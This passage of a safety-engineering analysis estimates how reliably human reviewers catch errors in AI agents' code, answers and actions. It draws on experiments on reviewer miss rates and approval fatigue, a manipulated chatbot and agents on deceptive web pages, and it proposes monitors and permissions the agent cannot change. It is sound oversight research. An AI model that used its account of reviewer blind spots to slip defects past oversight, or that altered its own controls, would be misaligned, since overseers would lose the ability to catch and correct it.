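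If the number of changes doubles and the reviewers' hours don't, the old test result may no longer apply, because reviewers had twice as long for each change when it was measured. Workload can also affect how quickly attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was 2%, and the decline then got faster. A company could check for the same pattern in its own reviewers by comparing detection of seeds early and late in a review session.

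**New staff.** A team's average can hide one weak reviewer. Suppose four reviewers each miss 5% of serious defects, and a newcomer who misses 40% replaces one of them. If the four share the work equally, the team's miss rate rises to almost 14%, and the review no longer qualifies for a tenfold credit. The company could have the newcomer work alongside an experienced reviewer until the newcomer has been tested on enough seeded defects.

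Reviewers' opinions of a changed interface are a poor substitute for a new test. The new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate, so they would probably have called it an improvement.

Frequent model changes also leave the company less time to collect enough test results. If it replaces the model every three months, its reviewers see only 1,200 changes from each one. Using 59 seeds in that period means adding about one for every 20 real changes, a slightly higher rate than airports use. A company with 200 changes a quarter would need almost one seed for every three real changes, and its reviewers would soon expect a defect in every few changes they opened. That company could use fewer seeds and accept that they can't support a tenfold credit, or it could keep each model for longer.

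## How often people catch errors in AI output

A company without its own test results can use published experiments to get a rough estimate of its reviewers' miss rate. The most useful experiments include outputs that the researchers know to be defective, so they can count how many of those outputs people accept. A tenfold credit requires a miss rate of 0.1 or less. In most experiments on AI-written code and computer-using agents, people missed about half the defects or more. Only one result, for dictated medical notes, comes close to 0.1.

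### Code written by AI

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers each to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Although the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions, the programmers left 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) unfixed.

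A reviewer at a hold point has an easier job, because they only have to notice the defect and reject the change. The programmers noticed 32 of the 71 defects, including four they failed to fix. By that standard, they missed 55%.

The programmers checked more than they had to in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, the programmers produced evidence that showed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

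In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer's confidence that the code met every requirement was 4 or 5 out of 5. A rule that reviewers must reject any code they are unsure about would therefore have stopped few of these defects.

The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The second figure is close to the 5.5 minutes per change in the running example, although it includes time spent working with the agent. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that more time would have helped, since someone who finds a defect also needs time to fix it.

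Some researchers have proposed that developers review an AI system's assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They had 86 programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, each judge ten assertions, half of which were wrong. The programmers accepted 51% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones.

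Some errors were much harder to see than others. One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion kept repeats from the first list, so it would have raised an error on some correct results. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Plain-English explanations did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, the programmers were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation. An incomplete summary from an agent could have the same effect.

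Warnings don't reliably solve the problem either. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an insecure method, to 76 people. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame their reliance on its advice.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted wrong suggestions in a tool that completes lines of code, such as decreasing a counter that should increase. The 55 students who used it didn't know about the errors. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with a single keypress also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Some correlation is inevitable, since anyone who accepts everything accepts the errors too. But a company could easily record how often and how quickly its reviewers approve changes, and use planted errors to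 test those who approve nearly everything within seconds.

### Answers and actions of computer-using agents

The final experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* measured how often people missed errors by an agent that looks things up on the web. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. They accepted 22 of the 48 wrong answers (46%) and rejected two of the 48 correct ones (4%).

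Participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In an earlier study in the same paper, for example, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three got to the correct answer.

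Dangerous actions can be even easier to miss. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, described earlier, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested live supervision. Twenty-two people watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, working on pages with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. They didn't know the study was about manipulation. They could pause the recording, and letting it continue counted as approval. They avoided the manipulation about 85% of the time, averaged over 16 designs.

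That looks fairly close to the 90% needed for a tenfold credit, but much of the success was due to the agent. In a separate test without supervisors, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask the user what to do on the other five. On those five, people supervising the agent fell for the manipulation 46% of the time on average, ranging from 18% for a confusingly worded question to 75% for a page that made registration look compulsory when it wasn't.

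The supervisors also tended to look only where the agent was looking. Some inspected the product the agent had chosen and ignored the alternatives. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the page and realised the bags might be too small.

### Factual and professional text

There is less evidence on how often people catch errors in text. The trials described earlier, in which doctors were given wrong diagnostic advice, measured whether the doctors reached the right diagnosis, not how many defective documents they approved.

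The best result comes from medical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures describe the same notes before and after review, about 12% of the errors remained. That is an eightfold reduction, just short of a tenfold credit.

Speech recognition makes errors that are unusually easy to spot, such as a wrong word in a sentence that otherwise makes sense. Newer systems also summarise the conversation and can leave things out. According to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

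*LLM-assisted medical documentation* describes other errors that a reader could miss. An AI system might suggest a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient, which looks reasonable, when the patient doesn't take their treatment reliably and needs to come back in three months. A doctor would have to check the suggestion against the patient's history to see the problem.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently correct names, doses and details of tests. The number of corrections doesn't show how many such errors get through, because many corrections could mean that reviewers are careful, that the drafts are bad, or both.

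Readers may have no sense that something is wrong when they miss an error. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-written text, some of it false. Their brain responses to false and accurate words differed only when they recognised the falsehood. This fits the high confidence of participants in the coding experiments, although a small study of brain signals could miss a vague suspicion.

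### The results side by side

| What people reviewed | People | Items each | Share defective | Time | Did they know errors were possible? | Miss rate | Sound items rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions from a coding agent | 36 programmers | 6 | A third silent, a third visible | 5.8 minutes on average when they missed a silent defect, 10.8 when they caught it | Partly; they knew the checks were incomplete | 61% | — |
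| AI-written assertions | 86 programmers | 10 | Half | About 2 minutes on average | Yes; they had to judge each one | 51% | 26% |
| A web agent's answers | 12 technology employees | 8 | Half | 5 minutes, loosely enforced | Yes; they had to judge each one | 46% | 4% |
| A web agent on manipulative pages | 22 adults | 8 | All | Length of the recording, plus pauses | No | 46% where the agent needed help; 15% overall | No sound pages |
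| Dangerous commands in permission prompts | 1,053 testers | 1 dangerous command | One prompt per session | During a coding session | They knew it was an evaluation | 86% | — |
| Dictated medical notes | — | — | 64% | — | — | About 12% | — |

Several of these experiments are small, but they are large enough to compare with 0.1. If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 60% for the web agent's answers, and from about 49% to 71% for the silent defects. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider, but they would still be far above 10%.

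At a miss rate of 50%, review only halves the risk. In the running example, 1.2 serious defects a year would get past the reviewers, compared with 0.24 at a miss rate of 10%.

One function in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues shows why the last column matters. Of the programmers who saw its wrong assertion, 82% rejected it, but 82% of those who saw the correct assertion rejected that too, so the first figure alone is not evidence that they could tell the two apart. The experiment with manipulative pages can't reveal indiscriminate rejection, because a supervisor who stopped the agent every time would have had a perfect score.

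Wrong rejections also take a lot of reviewers' time. If the reviewers in the running example rejected 26% of sound changes, they would wrongly reject about 1,250 a year. At 15 minutes each, explaining these rejections and checking the new versions would take 312 of the reviewers' 440 hours.

### Why agreement about research proposals is not a catch rate

Even experts have no answer key for some AI output. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the researchers were strongly confident in those scores.

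Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the test's labels on 77% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%.

The label on each pair records which proposal the researchers preferred. Both proposals could be good, or both could have a fatal flaw, so 23% can't be treated as the experts' miss rate. A reviewer at a hold point has to decide whether a single output is acceptable, which is a different task from picking the better of two proposals.

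The labels can also be wrong. Suppose that every pair really does have a better proposal, and that the label and another researcher each identify it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives q ≈ 0.87. If the labels were always right, the researcher would be right 77% of the time instead. And if researchers share a mistaken belief about what makes a good proposal, they could agree often and still be wrong together. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these possibilities.

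The agreement rate also depends on which pairs the test includes and how Baig and colleagues calculate it. Before any discussion, agreement was 53%, hardly better than guessing. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion, and to 77% once the test included only pairs with a large difference in score. A more common calculation, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. In ordinary work, experts also have to judge the close calls.

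More time might help. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. But even with more time, a company without an agreed definition of a defective proposal can't plant one in the queue or count how many its experts miss, so it has no PFD to put in the calculation. It could still measure how well reviewers do on narrower checks, such as noticing that a proposed experiment has no control group.

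### Where people catch more

People catch more errors when they can compare the output directly with a specific requirement. In the coding experiment, programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and only 8% in the hardest task. In the experiment with assertions, 75% of participants noticed that one assertion omitted the requirement that every number be whole. They could go through the requirements one by one and see that one was missing. But the assertion about repeated numbers looked complete, and they would have had to think of an example to find the error.

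A list of requirements may help too, if it draws attention to what the output has to achieve. In the second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people judged an agent's answers using three kinds of summary. They correctly handled 65% of the wrong answers when the summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but only 39% when it was a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. When the researchers built such a list into the new interface described earlier, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, the same number as without it.

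Knowledge that doesn't come from the AI also helps people catch errors. A doctor who checks a dictated note usually knows what the patient said. In the experiment with manipulative pages, participants also did some tasks without the agent. In one task, they knew they wanted only one item, and 70% noticed and removed an extra one that the shop had secretly added to the basket. Only 20% avoided the design that hid relevant information, because they had no reason to look for it.

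A well-timed pause by an agent can alert the person supervising it to a problem. Only 33% of people working alone dealt with the box that was already ticked, compared with 80% of those supervising the agent. For confusingly worded questions, the figures were 45% and 82%. Operator had stopped to ask at both of these designs. It had also stopped at the page that made registration look compulsory, but there supervisors did worse than people working alone (25% compared with 40%). Many people seem to regard creating an account as normal, so the pause didn't make them suspicious.

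Long sessions probably make reviewers worse. In a pilot study, Kaufman and colleagues found that people began to lose attention after ten assertions, so they limited the experiment to ten. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judged whether news texts were real or fake and whether a machine had written them. After about 30 texts, accuracy fell and people increasingly answered "fake". However, the 1,054 participants averaged only about two judgements each, so few can have reached 30, and their task was different from finding errors.

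Each reviewer in the running example reads about 23 changes a week. That is manageable at five a day, but a reviewer who saves them all for a two-hour session on Friday will have read well over ten by the end.

Even these favourable results are mostly below 90%. The airport screeners described earlier have a narrow task, training and constant feedback, and they caught 79% of the smuggled items in covert tests. A company that combines several of these conditions might catch a larger share of errors than reviewers did in any one experiment, but it would have to measure the result.

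### Which way laboratory conditions push the results

Most of the differences between these experiments and ordinary work suggest that reviewers at work would miss a larger share of defects. The largest difference is how common defects are. In most of the experiments, between a third and all of the items had defects, compared with 1 in 2,000 changes in the running example. The experiments on visual search showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.

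The coding experiment hints that attention can fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between that failure and the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure. In the running example, almost every serious defect comes after a long series of sound changes.

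Participants are also more alert than people at work. The programmers in the coding experiment missed 72% of silent defects in the first three tasks. After learning which of their solutions had failed, they missed 49% in the next three. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but several said they had become more suspicious. People missed about half of the errors when researchers asked them directly whether each item was correct, and far more in the permission experiment, where the dangerous command interrupted other work. The tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to alertness.

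Few experiments reproduce the pressure to finish. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular users of AI, who described accepting its work without much checking when they were in a hurry or when it had recently done well.

Outside the laboratory, some people don't check AI output at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically. These reports can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because people rarely report an agent that worked correctly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies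 Perplexity and Anthropic both describe approval fatigue, in which users start approving requests without reading them, as a core weakness.

Other laboratory conditions make people miss more errors than they would at work. Participants have little at stake, and one programmer in the coding experiment admitted to making less effort for that reason. They also work on unfamiliar code, while a company's reviewers may know theirs well. Researchers choose defects that aren't obvious, although the defects that reach the reviewers in the running example have also passed the automated tests.

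Inexperience is a less certain explanation for missed errors. In the coding experiment, self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience improved accuracy. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) cites work by Naiakshina and colleagues, who repeated a password-storage study with students, freelancers and company developers and concluded that students are a valid substitute for professionals in such research. Having more senior reviewers is therefore not enough reason for a company to dismiss these miss rates.

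Records from real companies avoid artificial conditions, but they make misses hard to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether developers at one company had to fix AI-written changes more often after merging them. Within seven days of merging an AI-written change, developers made a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other changes. But they also added a feature 4.8 points more often, so they may simply have been busier. The lack of a clear increase in fixes could mean that reviewers had caught the AI's errors, that there were few errors to catch, or that nobody had found them yet.

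## Deciding how much credit to give

A team that has checked every condition has only a few credit values to choose from in a LOPA, and none of them is for a twofold reduction in risk. Human review would therefore earn no credit at the miss rates in most of these experiments.

### The scale of credit

| Credit | PFD | When a team may claim it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | The response fails any condition, or its estimated PFD is worse than 0.1 |
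| Tenfold | 0.1 | The response meets every condition |
| Up to a hundredfold | 0.01 at best | The plant has taken exceptional care, and manages the alarm and the operator together as a safety system |

Bridges and colleagues would give no credit to a response with an estimated PFD of 0.12, which is harsh because such a response would stop 88% of accidents. They also limit the credit to tenfold, even for operators who never fail a drill.

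HSE allows more credit at the upper end. It calls 0.1 the typical failure probability for an operator in a well-designed system and 0.01 the best. To claim 0.01, a plant has to take exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and keep monitoring and reviewing them. That figure covers only the operator. If the sensor, alarm and valve together fail on another 1% of demands, the whole response fails on about 2%, so it reduces risk fiftyfold rather than a hundredfold.

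HSE's guidance for inspectors divides the alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes, depending on whether they are credited with more than a tenfold reduction in risk. Above that level, the alarm and the operator's response have to meet IEC 61511 as one safety system, so a company can't claim a twentyfold reduction just by arguing that its people are unusually good.

### What companies claim in practice

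Companies don't all follow this scale. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some allow no credit for alarms in a LOPA, while others allow up to hundredfold credit. The paper draws on exida's survey of more than 200 safety practitioners. Stauffer's *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)* reports that 10% of them took no credit, about 35% took less than tenfold and 43% took tenfold. The remaining 12% or so presumably include those who took more.

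The 35% do not fit the usual scale. Stauffer suggests that they may use a more quantitative version of LOPA, in which a PFD of 0.3 could be legitimate. A company that used such a version for human review could enter a miss rate of 0.5 if it had measured that rate.

The survey is more than a decade old, and it recorded what practitioners claim, not how often operators respond correctly. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot doubts that companies do enough to ensure a credited response has a 90% chance of success. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) report that most companies they deal with accept the need to test equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Practitioners probably claimed many of the survey's tenfold credits without testing how operators respond.

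### The dispute over 0.1

After the Buncefield fire, HSE asked its laboratory to examine how fuel depots were using LOPA. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covered 15 analyses, seven of them in detail. In 11 of the 15, both protection layers depended on an operator responding to an alarm. The analysts usually gave the operator and the tank gauge a failure probability of 0.1 each, figures they had copied from IEC 61511 without evidence that either applied to their site.

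Many of the analyses also counted the same equipment or people more than once:

- At one company, the two alarms shared a control computer, so a single fault could silence both.
- Another appeared to count an operator's monitoring of the delivery twice, once as a reason why overfills would seldom start and again as a protection layer.
- A third claimed three layers with so many parts in common that Chambers and colleagues doubted they would be effective. It also divided its risk by five for staff training and by two for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. That amounts to a tenfold credit for measures that can't stop a tank from overflowing.

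Chambers and colleagues worked only from the companies' documents, and their conclusions are not HSE policy. Their review also gives some support for 0.1. One company estimated its operators' errors from the conditions on its own site and calculated a PFD of 0.079 for the whole response. The reviewers did not accept that figure because some of the inputs didn't match their stated sources, but they thought the analysis supported 0.1 as the lowest PFD the company could claim.

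Part of the disagreement is about what the 0.1 covers. One company assumed that the gauge and the operator each fail on 10% of demands, which gives the whole response a failure probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Chambers and colleagues considered 0.19 reasonable as a minimum. Bridges and colleagues apply the 0.1 limit to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so the same response would get no credit under their rule. To meet that limit, the operator has to fail on fewer than 10% of demands, because equipment failures count toward it too.

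Bridges and Dowell defend the tenfold credit for responses that a plant has tested, and point to the 98 drills without a failure. They add that people who distrust operators tend to forget that instruments fail too. While CCPS was preparing its 2015 book, several companies shared studies of how often relief valves were unavailable. The valves themselves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands, but in 1% to 4% of cases staff had disabled them by leaving a nearby isolation valve closed, even though a tag said it was sealed open. The book's committee decided that a relief valve with such isolation valves should get a PFD of only 0.1, the same tenfold credit that Bridges and Dowell defend for operators, until an independent audit shows an error rate below 0.5%.

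The two sides partly agree. Chambers and colleagues found that analysts pick values from a list and never validate them, and Bridges and colleagues also call this a major problem. A plant has a good case for 0.1 if it has designed the response well and tested it, but not if it has only copied the number. A company that has appointed reviewers for its AI system but never measured what they miss doesn't have a good case for 0.1 either.

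### Judging the four review arrangements

The table applies the conditions to the four ways of arranging human review. "By design" means a company can meet the condition if it sets up the review to do so.

| Condition | Hold point | Review of flagged items | Live supervision | Audit after the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear signal | Not met. Defective items look like the rest of the queue | By design. The flag has to be specific and seldom false | Not met. The supervisor has to spot one bad action among many normal ones | Not met. Bad records look like good ones, and a sample leaves most of them out |
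| Enough time | By design. Items can wait, but reviewers need enough hours | By design. Flagged items have to wait for the reviewer | By design for actions that the company can delay or undo. Otherwise not met | By design for later harm. Not met for immediate harm |
| Independence from the cause | By design. The reviewer isn't the requester and has evidence that the AI did not produce | By design. The flag also has to come from a separate monitor | By design. The supervisor needs a log that the AI doesn't write | By design. The auditor needs such a log too |
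| Training and instructions | By design, for defects that the company can describe | By design. Each kind of flag needs a set response | By design. The supervisor needs explicit rules for stopping the AI | By design. The auditor needs explicit criteria |
| Power to act | Met. Nothing takes effect without approval | By design. A flag has to block the item | By design. The stop control also has to halt whatever the AI has started | By design for effects that the company can undo. Otherwise not met |
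| Tested response | By design, with planted defects | By design. The test has to cover the monitor and the reviewer together | By design, with planted bad actions in an isolated copy | By design, with planted defects in the records |

Only review of flagged items can meet every condition, but as most companies run it, it isn't necessarily the safest arrangement, because unflagged items take effect without anyone looking at them. If the monitor that flags items misses more than 10% of serious defects, that alone rules out a tenfold credit.

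A hold point falls short only because it gives the reviewer no signal to respond to. The obvious improvement is to keep holding every item and add a monitor that flags suspicious ones. An absent reviewer would still cause only a delay. If the company wants to claim credit for responding to the flags, the same limit on the monitor applies.

A company whose reviewers catch 95% of planted defects without a signal could fairly argue that the signal shouldn't matter. Bridges and colleagues regard a site's own results as the strongest kind of evidence, and a good test of inspection is better evidence than a figure for alarms borrowed from elsewhere. A team that accepts this argument should record the credit as an exception that applies only to the kinds of defect tested and only while testing continues. Few companies are likely to get such a result, given how many errors people missed in the published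 experiments.

### The running example with each level of credit

In the running example, 2.4 serious defects a year pass the automated tests and reach the reviewers. Suppose the company tolerates 0.1 harmful releases a year, or one in ten years.

| Assumption about the review | Miss rate | Harmful releases per year | Compared with the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No credit | 1 | 2.4 | 24 times too many |
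| High dependence on the AI | 0.55 | 1.3 | 13 times too many |
| Tenfold credit | 0.1 | 0.24 | 2.4 times too many |
| Miss rate needed to meet the target | 0.042 | 0.1 | Meets it |

The company misses its target even if its reviewers get the full tenfold credit. To meet it by review alone, the reviewers would have to catch about 96% of serious defects. That is a 24-fold reduction, well above HSE's boundary, so a plant in the same position would have to meet IEC 61511. Chambers and colleagues say companies find it hard to show that an existing system meets that standard, especially if it contains a programmable part. It would presumably be even harder to show this for an AI monitor.

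Adding a second reviewer from the same team doesn't solve the problem. Bridges and colleagues allow a work group, such as an operating shift, to count only once in a scenario. Two developers who share a team, a summary and a deadline would therefore count as one layer at most, and wouldn't earn the additional tenfold credit needed to reduce the figure to 0.024.

If dependence is high, a strict LOPA would give 2.4 releases a year, although the company should expect about 1.3. Claiming credit for the difference requires a more detailed study, such as a fault tree.

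None of these figures is precise. Bridges and colleagues put the uncertainty in a typical LOPA input at a factor of ten in either direction. They also warn against hoping that the errors will cancel out, because the same managers control the maintenance, training and staffing behind every input. A company that is careless about its tests may well be careless about its reviews too.

Bridges and colleagues cite nuclear power as a warning. Licensing calculations put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in a million per reactor per year. They count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or eight including three that they say were never made public, which is roughly one per 1,000 to 2,000 reactor-years. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets calculations for licensed designs against a worldwide total that includes Chernobyl, but that seems unlikely to explain such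 a large gap.

They advise trusting comparisons between options more than the results themselves. In the running example, the gap between 0.24 and the target of 0.1 is well within the uncertainty, but a 24-fold gap is harder to dismiss. The company's predicted frequency, unlike that of most plants, is also high enough to check. At 2.4 harmful releases a year, it should expect about five in two years, and if it finds 15, at least one of its assumptions is badly wrong. Finding none would be weaker evidence, since some defects stay hidden.

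### Earlier attempts to apply protection layers to AI

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, carried out an early LOPA of people working with AI. Wen uses "AI" mainly for conventional control systems, alarms and automatic trips, so the study doesn't cover human review of language model output. It still illustrates what can go wrong when an analyst multiplies the failure probabilities of human and machine layers.

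The case is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could burst if the pressure gets too high. Wen assumes that a deviation is always present and multiplies four failure probabilities:

| Layer | Assumed PFD |
| --- | --- |
| Control system | 0.01 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Automatic trip | 0.01 |
| Manual shutdown | 0.01 |
| All four fail | 0.0000001 |

Two of these layers depend on people. If the same shift answers the alarm and carries out the manual shutdown, the rule about work groups allows credit for only one of the two layers. Without the credit for manual shutdown, the result is 0.00001, a hundred times higher.

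Wen also modelled the case with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event can depend on others. The network included causes such as fatigue, noise and loss of power, and gave an accident probability between 0.0000076 and 0.00011, roughly 76 to 1,100 times the LOPA result. Dependence between the layers can't explain all of the difference, because Wen also used much higher failure probabilities in the network, including 10% to 20% for a sensor. Still, the result depended heavily on the choice of method and inputs, and the simplest method gave the lowest accident probability.

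More recent work covers modern AI but is less quantitative. In the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), safety researchers ask whether the idea of "guardrails" is too simple for controlling AI risks, and look to safety engineering for more specific controls on general-purpose AI.

The most detailed treatment is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It sets out three arguments that a nuclear operator could make for using an AI component: that the component's failures do no harm, that something else in the system prevents the harm, or that the component removes larger risks than it adds. An operator may need different arguments for different hazards.

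Adelard is cautious about relying on human review to argue that something other than the AI prevents the harm. It considers having a person approve key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites, but warns that this may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. It also notes that people will find it difficult to tell a wrong but highly plausible output from a correct one. How much oversight a system needs depends on how critical the task is, how much the AI does by itself and what its interface lets people see. These factors help a team design a review, but they don't provide a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

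Adelard advises against treating the confidence score an AI model gives its own output as a probability or using it in any reliability calculation. A company therefore can't turn a confidence score of 99% into a PFD of 0.01.

### What to use when review earns no credit

If a response doesn't qualify, a plant can redesign it or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on it. Chambers and colleagues noted in their review of the fuel depots that HSE preferred independent automatic shut-off systems wherever possible. Bridges and colleagues list devices that prevent a human error or make it harmless, and several have plausible counterparts for AI agents.

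| Plant device | How it works | Risk reduction in a plant | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captive key | A valve has to be in the safe position before the operator can remove the key that unlocks another | 100 times | The release system issues a one-time password only after a separate test has passed |
| Swing elbow | A section of pipe can connect to only one line at a time | 1,000 times | A session can reach customer records or the internet, but never both |
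| Spring-closing valve | The valve shuts when the operator lets go | 10–100 times | The agent's access expires unless a person renews it |
| Inherently safer design | The plant removes the hazard | 1,000 times | The agent works on a copy that contains no real customer records |

The risk reduction figures apply to plant equipment, so a company would have to establish its own for the counterparts. The counterparts also share some of the equipment's weaknesses. Operators can defeat a spring-closing valve by tying the handle open, and a developer could defeat expiring access with a script that renews it every hour.

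Adelard describes similar limits for AI components. Ordinary software can cap the value that an AI system sends to a pump, or a physical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far. If every output within the limits is safe, nobody has to recognise the AI system's bad outputs. Such limits work best when the range of outputs is simple. A company can rarely list every safe output of an agent that writes code, but it can restrict what the agent and its code can reach.

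For most companies, the practical options are permissions, reversible actions and staged release. Each one stops some defects and not others:

- **Permissions** limit what the code can do, whatever the agent wrote. If the database itself refuses to show customer records to anyone outside the support team, a missing check in the new code no longer exposes them.
- **Reversible actions** protect against damage that the company can undo, such as deleted files. They don't help once a stranger has copied the records.
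- **Staged release** means giving a change to a small share of customers first and withdrawing it automatically if something goes wrong. It catches defects that cause visible errors, but a missing permission check causes none, because the stranger's request succeeds.

The company in the running example could combine these options. Suppose that 0.8 of the 2.4 serious defects that pass the tests each year would expose customer records, and the other 1.6 would damage the service in other ways.

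| Kind of defect | Number per year | Engineered limit | Assumed PFD | Harmful releases per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposes customer records | 0.8 | Database permissions | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Damages the service | 1.6 | Staged release with automatic withdrawal | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Total | 2.4 | | | 0.17 |

Without any credit for human review, the company gets 0.17 harmful releases a year, fewer than the 0.24 it would get from reviewers with the full tenfold credit. A few customers would still receive a defective change before the company withdrew it, so the team has to analyse that smaller harm as a separate scenario.

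The total is still above the target of 0.1. The company can close the gap by making serious defects rarer. Bridges and colleagues complain that some LOPA users treat protection layers as critical but not the initiating event, although reducing its frequency is a very effective way to reduce risk. If a better model or clearer requests cut the agent's serious defects from 1 in 200 changes to 1 in 400, with everything else unchanged, the total would fall to 0.08 a year.

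These limits have to pass the same checks as a reviewer. The agent must not be able to change the database permissions or the rule for withdrawing a release, and the company has to test both regularly. They are easier to test than people, because an unauthorised request either opens a customer record or it doesn't. But tight limits reduce what the AI can do, and Adelard warns that a company can lose much of the benefit of using AI as a result. For example, an agent that works only on a copy without real records can't fix a fault that appears only in the real ones.

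### Why uncredited review may still be worth having

A safeguard can be useful without qualifying as a protection layer. According to HSE, ordinary alarms usually get no credit as safety systems, but they let operators correct problems early, so the automatic systems have to act less often.

Suppose the reviewers in the running example miss 55% of serious defects. If there were no other safeguards after the tests, they would still prevent about 1.1 harmful releases a year and spend 440 hours doing so, or about 410 hours per release prevented. That is worthwhile if a leak of customer records would cost the company more than those 410 hours do. The calculation leaves out the benefits of reviewers finding minor faults and learning how the code works.

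Each defect a reviewer catches is also a near miss that the company can investigate. Bridges and colleagues think a plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with losses, but put the industry's actual figure at about two. If a company only rejects the defective change, it loses the chance to find out why the agent wrote it and why the tests didn't detect it.

People may start to rely on a review that has earned no credit. For example, a manager who sees that a person approves every change may agree to drop the staged release or give the agent wider permissions. The written analysis should therefore state that the review has no credit, so that nobody can later use the review to justify removing a credited protection.

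Engineered limits also change where review is most useful. Once the limits have cut harmful releases to 0.17 a year, the same reviewers would prevent fewer than 0.08 a year, at about 5,800 hours of review for each one prevented. The defects that still get through will mostly be ones that cause no error message, such as a slightly wrong payment calculation. The company would do better to have reviewers spend most of their time on changes that could contain such defects than to spread their hours evenly over 4,800 changes.
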